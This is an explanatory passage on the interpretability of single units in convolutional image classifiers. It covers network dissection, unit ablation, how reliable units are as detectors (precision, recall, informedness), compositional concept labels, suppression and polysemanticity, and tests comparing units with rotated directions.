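This fits the weaker correlation that Zhou and colleagues found between IoU and the largest class drop. They suggest that units matching a concept contribute to many classes, so removing one reduces accuracy on any single class less than removing a unit devoted to that class would. A wheel unit that helps recognise buses, ambulances and bicycles would be an example.

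The two studies are harder to reconcile on overall accuracy. If units with a high IoU are important to many classes, removing one should lower overall accuracy more than removing a unit that is important to only one class. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite in AlexNet. One possible explanation is that Bau and colleagues counted how many classes had a unit among their four most important, not how much accuracy those classes lost without it. Every class has four most important units, even if removing any of them barely affects its accuracy, so a unit could be in the top four for many classes and still have a small total effect. The studies also used different networks and measures of accuracy.

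Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They labelled each unit with a logical combination of up to ten concepts instead of a single concept, which raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. The higher a unit's IoU, the more accurate the whole network tended to be on inputs where that unit was strongly active, with a correlation of 0.31.

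A correlation of 0.31 means that differences in IoU account for about 10% of the variation in accuracy. It also does not directly measure how much the network relies on a unit, because Mu and Andreas did not remove any units for this comparison. If a bed unit is active mostly on bedrooms and bedrooms are easy to recognise, the network will tend to be accurate when the unit is active, even if it does not use the unit.

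In the same comparison on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The units that best fitted a simple description responded to superficial clues, such as the word "sitting" in the second sentence, and the model did worse when they were active. The link between easily described units and good performance therefore depends on whether the concepts in the descriptions are useful for the task, as objects and parts usually are for scene recognition.

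*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes units shared by two classes in a general-purpose audio model. Silencing 26 units specific to both "classical" and "jazz" affected how the model classified music by genre, while silencing random units had no effect. The test silenced all 26 together, so it does not show how much any one of them matters.

A more direct test for wheel units would follow a proposal by Leavitt and Morcos (2020) in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They object that many studies show only that selective units exist, which is weak evidence that a network needs them. A stronger hypothesis would predict that removing a unit lowers accuracy on images containing its feature, and that the drop is larger for more selective units. For wheels, this would mean ranking a layer's units by how well they match wheels, removing them one at a time, and comparing the drops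 in accuracy on photographs with and without visible wheels.

The proposal includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on a combination of units than on any single unit. To test this, researchers would also remove the direction that best represents wheels and check whether this lowers accuracy on the photographs with wheels more than removing the best wheel unit does.

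## Is a wheel unit a reliable wheel detector?

Calling a unit a wheel detector suggests that its activation can show whether a photograph contains a wheel. Such a detector could make two kinds of error. It could fail to activate for photographs with wheels, or activate for photographs without them. Network dissection counts neither kind, and a unit can meet its cut-off of 0.04 IoU while making many errors of both kinds. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, counted these errors for object classes.

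They ran ImageNet's training photographs through an AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly, so that its mistakes would not count against its units. They examined 233 units of conv5 and about 5,000 units of the first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. A unit in a fully connected layer outputs one number per image instead of a map.

### How accurate does a detector have to be?

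A threshold turns a unit into a yes-or-no test. An image of the class above the threshold is a hit, and any other image above it is a false alarm. Four measures describe the result:

- precision = hits / all images above the threshold
- recall (or hit rate) = hits / all images of the class
- specificity = other images not above the threshold / all other images
- informedness = recall + specificity − 1

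Informedness is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one whose result doesn't depend on the image. For each unit, Gale and colleagues searched for the class and threshold that gave the highest informedness. To measure precision, they set the threshold so that only 60 images lay above it. This follows the 2014 survey by Zhou and colleagues, in which people named each unit based on its top 60 images.

The strictest standard for a detector is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person or thing. Researchers say a unit meets this standard, and call it localist, if every image of its class activates it more than any image outside the class. A more lenient standard, which Gale and colleagues also consider, requires a threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic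 Interpretability* (2025) describes a common and even less strict criterion, that a unit represents a concept if its activation can be used to classify the concept successfully. This criterion doesn't specify how accurate the classification must be.

### The Monarch butterfly unit

The images that most activate unit 1199 of fc6 make it look like a more reliable detector of Monarch butterflies than it is. Of the top 60 images, 59 show Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. But the collection has 1,241 Monarchs, so recall at this threshold is only 5%, and 72 of the Monarchs do not activate the unit at all.

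The unit misses most Monarchs at the high threshold, and a lower one catches more of them but also many more other images. The unit's highest informedness is 0.82, and Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the threshold that gives this value are not Monarchs. Their counts imply slightly less, about 98.7% at most.

None of the units examined was localist. The closest was unit 255 of fc7, for which 8% of Monarch images scored above all images from other classes. Bowers and colleagues had earlier found localist units for letters and words in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. These units appeared when the networks had to remember several words together, but not when they learned words singly. An image classifier names only one thing per image, so localist units may be unnecessary. The networks' different sizes could also explain the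 result.

### Why nearly all the alarms are false

The false alarms say as much about how rare Monarchs are as about the unit. An informedness of 0.82 could come, for example, from a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92. The unit would then have

- 0.90 × 1,241 ≈ 1,100 hits
- 0.08 × 720,295 ≈ 57,600 false alarms

so about 98% of its alarms would be false. If half the photographs showed Monarchs, the same recall and specificity would make only 8% of alarms false. With Monarchs as rare as they are, specificity would have to reach about 99.8% before half the alarms were correct.

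Wheels are much more common. If 5% of photographs showed a wheel, a wheel unit with the same recall and specificity would have 4,500 hits and 7,600 false alarms in 100,000 photographs. About 63% of its alarms would be false, which is still too many to rely on the unit alone.

The network can combine evidence from several units. In the Monarch example, an alarm is about 11 times as likely on an image of a Monarch as on another image (0.90 / 0.08), so one alarm raises the odds of a Monarch from 1 in 580 to about 1 in 52. If three such units made independent errors, alarms from all three would make a Monarch more likely than not.

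In practice, units with the same label tend to make errors on the same pictures. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) studied a fully connected layer of a ResNet trained on scenes in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*. Three units labelled "skyscraper" were active on 55%, 70% and 52% of pictures without skyscrapers. All three were active together on 29% of these pictures, compared with about 20% if their errors had been independent. Requiring all three to be active still reduced false positives considerably, and it detected 95% of skyscraper pictures.

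A unit labelled "buffet" exceeded a fifth of its maximum activation on 12.4% of pictures without a buffet. How often the unit is wrong when it passes that threshold also depends on how rare buffets are. If one photograph in 100 showed a buffet, more than nine in ten of the photographs that took the unit past the threshold would not show one. Dalal and colleagues conclude that the unit is wrong at most about 12.4% of the time when it indicates a buffet, but this mistakes the share of buffet-free pictures that activate the unit for the share of its detections that are false.

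### A perfect wheel unit would be a poor bus detector

A unit that detects a part or material should be active on images from more than one class. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes of equal size, and wheels appear in every image of 50 vehicle classes and in no others. A unit that is equally active on every image of those 50 classes and inactive on the rest is a perfect wheel detector. Scored as a school bus detector, it has a recall of 100% and a specificity of 95%, but 49 of every 50 images that activate it (98%) are false alarms. This is the same rate as in the butterfly example, although all of these images show a wheel.

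Results for classes therefore cannot settle whether a unit detects a part such as a wheel. They do show that high class selectivity is no guarantee of a good class detector. With an activation of 1 on each vehicle class, the wheel unit's class selectivity index is

(1 − 49/999) / (1 + 49/999) = 0.91

Many AlexNet units combine a high index with low precision. Of the 2,239 fc7 units that Gale and colleagues examined, 1,487 had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. On average, the index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second-best. Unit 0 of fc7 scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top images was "orangutan", which made up 14% of them.

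### Units labelled "bus"

Buses allow a fairer test of concept labels, because three ImageNet classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus) together cover the concept. Gale and colleagues tested all the units that network dissection had labelled "bus" in one layer of each of three networks, 49 units in total. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the bus classes. The table shows five of the units.

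| Network and training images | Unit | IoU for bus | Buses that activate it | Other images that activate it | Buses in its top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places365 | 20 | 0.15 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 53 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 131 | 0.04 | 93.7% | 22.3% | 8 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 824 | 0.17 | 100.0% | 91.4% | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 494 | 0.11 | 99.0% | 82.4% | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 582 | 0.08 | 100.0% | 83.4% | 58 |

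All 49 units had a higher average activation on buses than on other images. A random set of 100 images would contain 0.3 buses on average, so 53 or 58 buses in a unit's top 100 is far above chance. These units respond to something that is more common in pictures of buses. But even the best unit had 42 images not labelled as buses in its top 100, so a strong activation alone is not enough to conclude that a photograph shows a bus. Some of those 42 may have a bus in the background, since ImageNet labels only one thing per photograph.

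In VGG-16, units with a higher IoU generally had more buses among their top images. This pattern was less consistent in GoogLeNet. In the version trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses had no buses among its top 100 images. Network dissection had scored the unit on a different dataset, Broden, so a label that fits a unit on one set of images may poorly describe its strongest responses on another.

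### Images made to activate a unit

Gale and colleagues also asked people to judge images designed to activate AlexNet's units. For each unit, an image-generating network produced 100 pictures that activated the unit strongly and still looked realistic. Five or six people saw the pictures together, said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if so.

| Layer | Units for which at least 80% of people said yes |
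|---|---|
| conv5 | 4.3% |
| fc6 | 3.1% |
| Output | 59.3% |

The output units are a useful comparison because training assigns each one a class. The test revealed no recognisable object for about 40% of them, so it probably misses some hidden units too. But such misses are not enough to explain a drop from 59% to under 5%.

However, people were told to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture. A unit for rippling water could fail this test and still match its concept well. The result is evidence against the idea that most hidden units detect whole objects, but weak evidence about units for materials.

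Even when people agreed on a name for a unit, it often differed from the class that other measures suggested. For one conv5 unit, everyone saw dogs and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class selectivity index indicated "monitor".

### The airplane unit compared with the butterfly unit

The best case for calling a hidden unit a detector is unit 150 of VGG-16, the airplane unit. Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet's two airplane classes, where it reached 85.6% balanced accuracy.

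Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so it can be converted to informedness:

informedness = 2 × 0.856 − 1 = 0.71

The butterfly unit's informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%. By this measure, the unit Gale and colleagues reject as a detector separates its class better than the one Bau and colleagues present as a detector. The two groups therefore disagree more about what "detector" should mean than about how well units perform.

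The airplane unit had a harder test than the butterfly unit, because its network had not trained on the test images, whereas the butterfly unit was scored on training images that its network had classified correctly. But the rarity of airplanes affects the unit's reliability just as much. Bau and colleagues do not report recall and specificity separately. If both were 85.6%, 100,000 photographs with 200 airplanes would give about 170 hits and 14,400 false alarms.

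Unit 150 is therefore a detector in the sense that it can sort a balanced set of photographs fairly well, and it also responds to airplanes in new kinds of images. But it would be a poor tool for finding airplanes in a large collection where they are rare.

### Better measures and recent tests

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a unit. They took correct labels for a concept and either removed half of them at random or added an equal number of wrong ones. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases, but only five clearly did: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds.

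Precision among top images failed because it does not penalise a description that is too broad. If a unit responds only to dogs, "animal" fits all its top images as well as "dog" does. When a concept is rare, balanced accuracy barely penalises a description that is too narrow. In the Monarch example, removing half the Monarch labels would lower informedness only from 0.820 to 0.819, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would fall by half, from 0.037 to 0.019. IoU passes both checks, so the problem with network dissection's "detectors" is more the low cut-off than the measure.

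Recent work still often emphasises hits. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generated pictures from descriptions of units near the end of a ResNet-50 and measured how often the pictures strongly activated the unit described. The rate was 45% for network dissection's labels and about 86% for the paper's own method. That method uses the same test to reject descriptions, so part of the improvement comes from this filtering. The rate also does not measure false alarms.

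Larger networks may not help either. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that using larger networks and datasets did not make single units easier to interpret.

A unit that activates for nearly all pictures of a concept can still be a poor detector of it, because it may also activate for most other pictures. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) examined 64 units in a fully connected layer of InceptionV3, a successor to GoogLeNet. They confirmed a unit's label if at least 80% of pictures found by searching for that label activated it. Unit 28, labelled "cars", passed with 97.5%, but 72.8% of pictures found with other labels also activated it. On a separate set of pictures, its activations were not significantly higher for cars than for other things. Unit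 61, also labelled "cars", was the better car detector even though fewer car pictures activated it (90.0%), because only 45.5% of other pictures did, and its activations were significantly higher for cars on the separate set.

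## What else does a water unit respond to?

Network dissection gives each unit a single label, so it cannot show whether a unit labelled "water" also responds to bridges, or only to some kinds of water. In their 2020 study of ResNet-18, Mu and Andreas described units using formulas that join several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. These formulas fit a unit's strongest responses better than one word does, but some of the improvement comes from using more words.

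### From a word to a formula

A formula selects pixels by the concepts they are marked with. "Water OR river" selects pixels marked with either concept, "bed AND bedroom" selects only those marked with both, and "water AND NOT blue" selects those marked as water but not as blue. Mu and Andreas used scene photographs with 1,105 marked concepts. As in network dissection, they took the region where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and measured the IoU between that region and the pixels each formula selects.

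There are too many formulas to test all of them, so the researchers used a beam search. It starts with the ten single concepts that have the highest IoU. It then extends each one with every other concept, keeps the ten best new formulas, and repeats this until the formulas reach a chosen length.

For unit 483 in the last convolutional layer, the formula grows from "water" to "water OR river" and then to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The invented numbers in the table show how each step can raise the IoU of a unit whose region covers 0.5% of all pixels.

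| Label | Area of the label | Overlap with the unit's region | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 2.0% | 0.30% | 0.30 / 2.20 = 0.14 |
| water OR river | 2.3% | 0.40% | 0.40 / 2.40 = 0.17 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1.0% | 0.36% | 0.36 / 1.14 = 0.32 |

Leaving blue water out of the label slightly reduces the label's overlap with the unit's strong responses, but it also removes more than half of the label's area, and the unit responds strongly to almost none of the water removed.

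The best single label can also be too narrow. Unit 106 has the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raises the IoU to 0.12, and a formula of ten raises it to 0.17. The longest formula includes pitches, baseball fields, and tennis, volleyball and badminton courts, but excludes football fields. The unit seems to respond to sports fields in general, but the list of concepts has no single word for them.

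Water labels can also be incomplete for other units in the layer. The best single label for unit 22 is "river", with an IoU of 0.035. "River OR bridge OR rope bridge" raises the IoU to 0.066, and Mu and Andreas describe the unit as responding to bridges, possibly over water. Unit 2 is labelled "sea", but its longest formula also includes marshes, islands and golf courses, and they summarise it as islands, grass and water.

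### How much of the better fit comes from length?

With formulas of up to ten concepts, the average IoU rose by 68%, from 0.059 to 0.099. It was unlikely to fall, because the search could still return a shorter formula if that fit better. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) point out in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that the highest possible IoU would approach 1 if formulas could be any length.

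A concept doesn't need to fit a unit well to improve its formula. Suppose the current formula and the unit's region share *I* pixels and together cover *U*. Adding a concept with OR brings in *i* new pixels inside the unit's region and *e* outside it. The IoU becomes (*I* + *i*) / (*U* + *e*), which is an improvement whenever

*i* / *e* > *I* / *U*

If the IoU is 0.06, a concept will raise it by adding more than six pixels inside the region for every 100 outside. The region covers 0.5% of all pixels, so a concept unrelated to the unit would add only about half a pixel inside for every 100 outside. Common concepts are therefore unlikely to raise the IoU by chance. Chance increases could happen more easily with rare concepts, marked in only a few photographs, and the search covers more than a thousand concepts.

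The improvement from using formulas instead of single labels is smaller on other measures than on IoU. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) measured detection accuracy, which is how much of a label's marked area lies within the unit's region. Formulas had a higher IoU than single labels for nearly every unit, but higher detection accuracy for only about half. Longer formulas generally had higher IoU and lower detection accuracy.

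La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, also measured how much of a unit's strongly active area its label covers. In ResNet-18, formulas of three concepts raised the average IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but raised this coverage only from 14% to 15%. Most of the strongly active area therefore remains outside the formula. Some of the uncovered area is the blurred edge of a coarse activation map, but the rest is a response that the formula doesn't describe. Scoring the formulas on photographs that the search hadn't used would show how much of the gain in IoU is real.

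### Did the search miss better formulas?

Beam search can also miss the best formula by discarding a partial formula that looks unpromising but would have led to it. In work first published in November 2025, La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU for a given length. For each partial formula, it calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach. If that limit is lower than the IoU another formula is certain to reach, the search drops the partial formula and all its extensions, because none of them can be the best.

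The 1,198 concepts can be combined into about 15 billion three-concept formulas. The new search took about 96 minutes per unit in ResNet-18, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search.

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the results with those of a beam search that kept five candidates at each step, half as many as Mu and Andreas had kept. The two searches gave different formulas for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161, a later convolutional network. Beam search failed slightly less often than these figures suggest, because some of the differing formulas had the same IoU, including 17% of those in ResNet-18 and 27% in DenseNet-161.

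Finding the best formula hardly improved the fit. For the units whose formulas differed, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, and by even less in the other two networks. Even the best formula of three concepts fits most units poorly.

The guaranteed search can, however, prevent a misleading label. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. No photograph in the collection shows a ball pit in a dining room, so there is no evidence for this. The guaranteed search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers, where it can be tested against the photographs.

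### Related concepts and unrelated ones

A unit with several concepts in its formula may still respond to one kind of thing. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their ten-concept formulas by hand. They judged that 88 (69%) combined concepts meaningfully and 40 (31%) were polysemantic.

Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, such as different kinds of tower. Another 28 responded to things that look alike but have unrelated names. One formula was "cradle OR bus OR fire escape", all of which have vertical rails, a feature nobody had marked in the photographs. The other ten responded to a narrower version of a marked concept. For example, unit 483 responds to water that isn't blue.

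With a sample of 128 units, the true share of polysemantic units in the layer could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 39%, even if every judgement was right. Another reader might also reverse some of the judgements. For example, Mu and Andreas classed a unit for columns and chandeliers as polysemantic, although the two often appear together in the ballrooms and throne rooms that its formula also lists, and they classed the unit for islands, grass and water as meaningful.

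### Turning the water blue

A formula that describes where a unit is active can also suggest how to change what the network predicts. Mu and Andreas found from the weights of ResNet-18's last layer that a unit for non-blue water is one of the main contributors to the score for "swimming hole", a Places365 class for natural pools where people swim. If the network relies on that unit, making the water blue should lower the swimming hole score.

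When researchers recoloured the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, ResNet-18's prediction changed to "grotto". They also tested the edited photographs on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, all trained on Places365, and report that blue water led to the grotto prediction in many of the models.

Because networks with different designs made the same mistake, Mu and Andreas suspect a bias in the training photographs. If the water is mostly green or brown in photographs of swimming holes and more often blue in those of grottoes, any network trained on them could learn to use colour to tell the two classes apart. Counting how many photographs in each class show each colour of water would test this directly.

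In another edit, they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, and ResNet-18's prediction changed to "clean room". They expected this because one of its units supports that class and also responds to ice and igloos. The other networks didn't consistently make this mistake, so it probably comes from how ResNet-18 developed and not from the photographs.

The swimming hole test is weaker evidence about the unit. Recolouring the water changes the input to every unit in the network, so units that respond to blue things may have raised the grotto score. The other networks don't contain this unit, though they may have similar ones. To isolate the unit's effect, researchers could recolour the water but hold the unit's activation at its original value. If the network then still predicted "swimming hole", the change to "grotto" would depend on the unit. Two units in the layer share the label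 "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", so they might need to hold both.

Mu and Andreas also chose the class, the photograph and the edit by hand, so this one success doesn't show how often blue water would change the prediction across photographs of swimming holes. In their tests of pasted objects, the network usually kept its original prediction when the object was too small, and some combinations worked much less reliably than the igloo.

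### Does blue suppress the unit?

"NOT blue" could mean that blue water fails to activate the unit, or that it lowers the unit's activation. The recolouring test can't distinguish between these, because it removes the non-blue water that activated the unit. Adding something blue while leaving the original water unchanged would be a better test.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of suppression. They say a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. A network can do this with a negative weight from a lower unit that responds to the concept, plus something else that keeps the unit active. For example, a unit with a weight of 1 from a water unit and −1 from a blue unit would be active on green water, but inactive on blue water that activates both lower units equally.

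Researchers tested for suppression using the 100 ImageNet photographs that most activated each unit in a network's last convolutional layer. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each photograph and measured the unit's average activation again. Some patches were random, and others came from the image regions that activated the unit most or least.

| Patch added | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
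|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered the average far more than random patches did, although each covered only a corner of the photograph. The effect was statistically significant for all 512 units in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 in a vision transformer.

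Suppression therefore seems common, but statistical significance is weak evidence of how much it matters for each unit. The VGG-19 averages also include negative values, which ReLU turns into zeros, so part of the measured drop may not affect the class scores.

Hesse and colleagues also tested the NOT terms in formulas found by the method of Mu and Andreas. For units whose formulas had a NOT term, they pasted in patches showing the excluded concept. In VGG-19, the average activation was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random ones, and in ResNet-50 it was 0.15 with both. So a NOT term usually describes where a unit isn't strongly active, rather than something that suppresses it. These networks were trained on ImageNet, so the result doesn't settle what "NOT blue" means for unit 483, but it makes it more likely that the term only describes where the unit isn't strongly active.

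The researchers also tested whether suppression changes predictions. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the unit that contributed most to the prediction, then bordered the photograph with the eight patches that activated that unit least. This changed the prediction for 84% of photographs, compared with 8% for random patches.

Most of that difference probably comes from units that the patches activate, rather than from absence. A patch showing another dog breed can lower the activation of a unit for the right breed, but it can also activate units for the wrong one. When the researchers prevented any unit's activation from rising, the patches changed 8.2% of predictions, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Lowering activations alone therefore has a real but much smaller effect, at least when the patches target a single unit.

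In the examples that Hesse and colleagues examined, the patches that suppressed a unit often came from classes similar to the one it supports. For example, features of the Leonberger, a dog breed, suppressed a unit important for the class "Border collie". Such a unit helps to separate two similar classes, but a label based only on what activates it would omit the features that suppress it.

### What labels leave out at weak activations

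The formulas so far describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. To cover the rest, La Rosa and colleagues sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five groups by strength and searched for a separate three-concept formula for each group. The table gives the results for the last layer of ResNet-18. A "default" label, such as "black OR blue OR grey", is one the method also produces for untrained networks.

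| Group of activations | Average IoU | Share with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The weakest activations have the highest IoU but the least informative labels, so a label with an IoU of 0.27 can be less informative than one with an IoU of 0.09. These activations cover large parts of the photographs, as do common colours, so the two overlap heavily whatever the network has learned.

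The middle groups are more informative. La Rosa and colleagues found that weaker activations often match general concepts such as sky or buildings, while stronger ones match more specific objects. The weaker activations also tend to surround the object that causes the strong ones. A water unit could therefore respond strongly to a river and weakly to its banks, and a label based on the strongest activations would cover only the river.

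Sometimes the groups have nothing in common. Unit 368, for example, matched windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full range, though they warn that this count is subjective. It isn't directly comparable with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found, because a unit now had to have related labels in all five groups to avoid being counted as polysemantic. If each group independently had a 69% chance of passing, only 0.69⁵, or 16%, of units would pass all five, and the other 84% would count as polysemantic. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that weak activations are less coherent than strong ones.

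The network appears to use these weaker responses. In the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), La Rosa masked different ranges of activation and found that masking the wider ranges changed predictions about as much as masking the narrow top range. Weak ranges usually include many more positions, so each weak activation probably has less effect. But ablating a unit removes its weak responses along with its strong ones, so when a class loses accuracy after its water unit is ablated, some of the loss may come from removing responses to things other than water.

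## Is a concept held by one unit or spread over many?

Naming a unit from its top images assumes that a single unit is a sensible thing to name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, doubted this. They compared single units with random directions, in which every unit of a layer gets a random weight. An image's value in a direction is

*v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*a*ₙ

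where the *a*'s are the units' activations and the *v*'s are the weights. A single unit is the case in which one weight is 1 and the others are zero.

Szegedy and colleagues took networks trained on handwritten digits, as well as AlexNet, and found the images that gave the highest values for single units and for random directions in a layer's activations. The images in both kinds of set seemed to have something in common. For example, the digits with the highest values in one random direction had a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the meaning is in the layer's activations as a whole, not in its individual units.

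They judged the images by eye and looked at only a few per direction. Also, two images with similar activations in every unit have similar values in every direction. If a late layer gives similar activations to similar images, the top images of almost any direction, including a random one, will tend to resemble one another. Coherent top images are then evidence that the layer gives similar images similar activations, but only weak evidence that the direction represents a particular concept.

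### What happens to the labels when the layer is rotated

Bau and colleagues counted concepts instead of judging units by eye. If single units are no more meaningful than random directions, network dissection should find about as many concepts in a randomly rotated layer as in the original. They rotated the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places and scored each of the 256 new combinations as if it were a unit. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations also lowered the number, and larger ones lowered it more.

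Rotating a layer's activations loses no information. In their longer account of network dissection, Zhou and colleagues checked that a network can also learn from the rotated activations. They kept AlexNet's convolutional layers fixed and trained new fully connected layers on top. Accuracy on Places365 was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A layer can therefore be just as useful for recognition when far fewer of its units match a concept.

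Mixing units at random hides a concept held by one of them. In a random combination of 256 units, a typical weight is 1/16 in size, so a wheel unit with an activation of 20 changes the combination by only about 1.25. If the other units have typical activations of 2, their combined contribution is typically about 2, and the wheel barely stands out.

Some of the rotated combinations still had consistent top images. Combinations for heads looked convincing, but their IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of single units. This probably explains much of what Szegedy and colleagues saw.

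The 80% may overstate the loss, since a unit whose IoU falls from 0.05 to 0.03 counts as a lost detector. But the ablation experiments also favour units over random directions. Zhou and colleagues found that removing random directions did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing units did. However, both tests compare units only with random directions, and a well-chosen direction might do better than any unit.

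### Why single units could be special

If a network only multiplied and added, nothing would favour one set of axes over another, because each layer could undo any rotation of the previous layer's output. ReLU changes this because it acts on each unit separately.

If a wheel unit has a value of 3 and a water unit has −2 before ReLU, ReLU turns these into 3 and 0. If the two values are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become their difference and their sum, each divided by √2, or 3.54 and 0.71. Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and reversing the rotation gives 3 and −2 again. The effect of ReLU therefore depends on the axes it is applied to.

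Training may line up concepts with units because thresholding and max pooling act on each unit's map separately. A wheel unit with a negative bias outputs zero when the evidence for wheels is weak, which removes noise before the next layer. A unit that mixes wheels and water cannot cut off weak evidence for one without affecting the other. This makes concept units plausible, but it is not enough to predict which concepts will get one.

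Batch normalization raised AlexNet's accuracy on the 205-class version of Places from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but Zhou and colleagues found far fewer units that matched concepts in the normalized network. They guess that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, which would mix the units. This guess still needs to be tested, because batch normalization rescales each unit separately and does not itself mix them.

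### Several units with the same label

Even where units match concepts well, a concept often has more than one matching unit. Bau and colleagues report that several units match "airplane" and several match "head" in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. In the 2017 version of the method, the two best airplane units in that layer had IoUs of 0.150 and 0.077, and the two best in ResNet-152 had 0.172 and 0.156. Slides in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, show two mountain units in AlexNet, with IoUs of 0.13 and 0.11. Several units in AlexNet's conv5 also have the label "water".

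It seems normal for an object to have more than one unit. In the networks trained on Places, objects that have any units have an average of about two each in AlexNet and about nine in ResNet.

Units selective for the same concept could be copies of one another, or they could respond to different varieties of it, as the six lamp units of the 2014 scene network did. This affects the results of ablation, because the remaining copies can compensate for one that is removed. But if only one unit responds to rivers and only one other to the sea, removing either will hurt recognition of some images.

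### Which object parts have their own units?

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari tested this for object parts. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and then on object detection. Their photographs had 105 kinds of part marked, from 16 kinds of object. They treated each peak in a unit's map as a detection. A peak gives only a rough position, so for each unit and part they fitted a correction that turned peaks into boxes of suitable size. They counted a detection as correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with a marked part.

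They then used a genetic algorithm to search for the set of units whose pooled detections worked best. The algorithm starts with many random sets and repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones. The table gives conv5 results in average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall and is 100 for a perfect detector.

| Part | Best single unit | Best set of units | Units in the set |
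|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle wheel | 57.1 | 63.2 | 16 |
| Person's head | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Horse's leg | 23.4 | 33.0 | 14 |
| Airplane body | 29.3 | 46.3 | 49 |
| Average over 105 parts | 19.0 | 24.2 | 18.8 |

One unit accounts for most of the score for bicycle wheels, and adding 15 others raises it by only six points. In conv4, a single unit scored 60.0 and no set of units scored higher. Car wheels were harder, with ten runs of the search choosing about 16 units on average and reaching 39.4.

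A layer seems to contain both near-copies and units for different varieties of a part. When the researchers chose the same number of units as the genetic algorithm did, but picked those with the best individual scores, the average over all parts was only 18.8, slightly below that of the best single unit. The top units often responded to the same appearance of a part, so they added false alarms without finding many new examples. The genetic algorithm did better by including units that were weaker alone but found other examples, such as wheels of a different size.

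The study counted a part as having a detector if the best set of units reached an average precision above 30. Only 34 of the 105 parts met this standard, even though the task was made easier by showing the network only cropped objects from images used in its training. Without the correction to the boxes, the average for the best single unit fell from 19.0 to 6.1.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also set units to zero and recorded how much the score of an object's class fell. On average, only nine of the 256 units clearly mattered for a class. Removing those nine lowered the average score of 69.2 by 48.6, while removing all the others lowered it by 28.8. For bicycles, the most important units responded to wheels. Human judges matched about 40% of the important units to a part, compared with 7% of all units.

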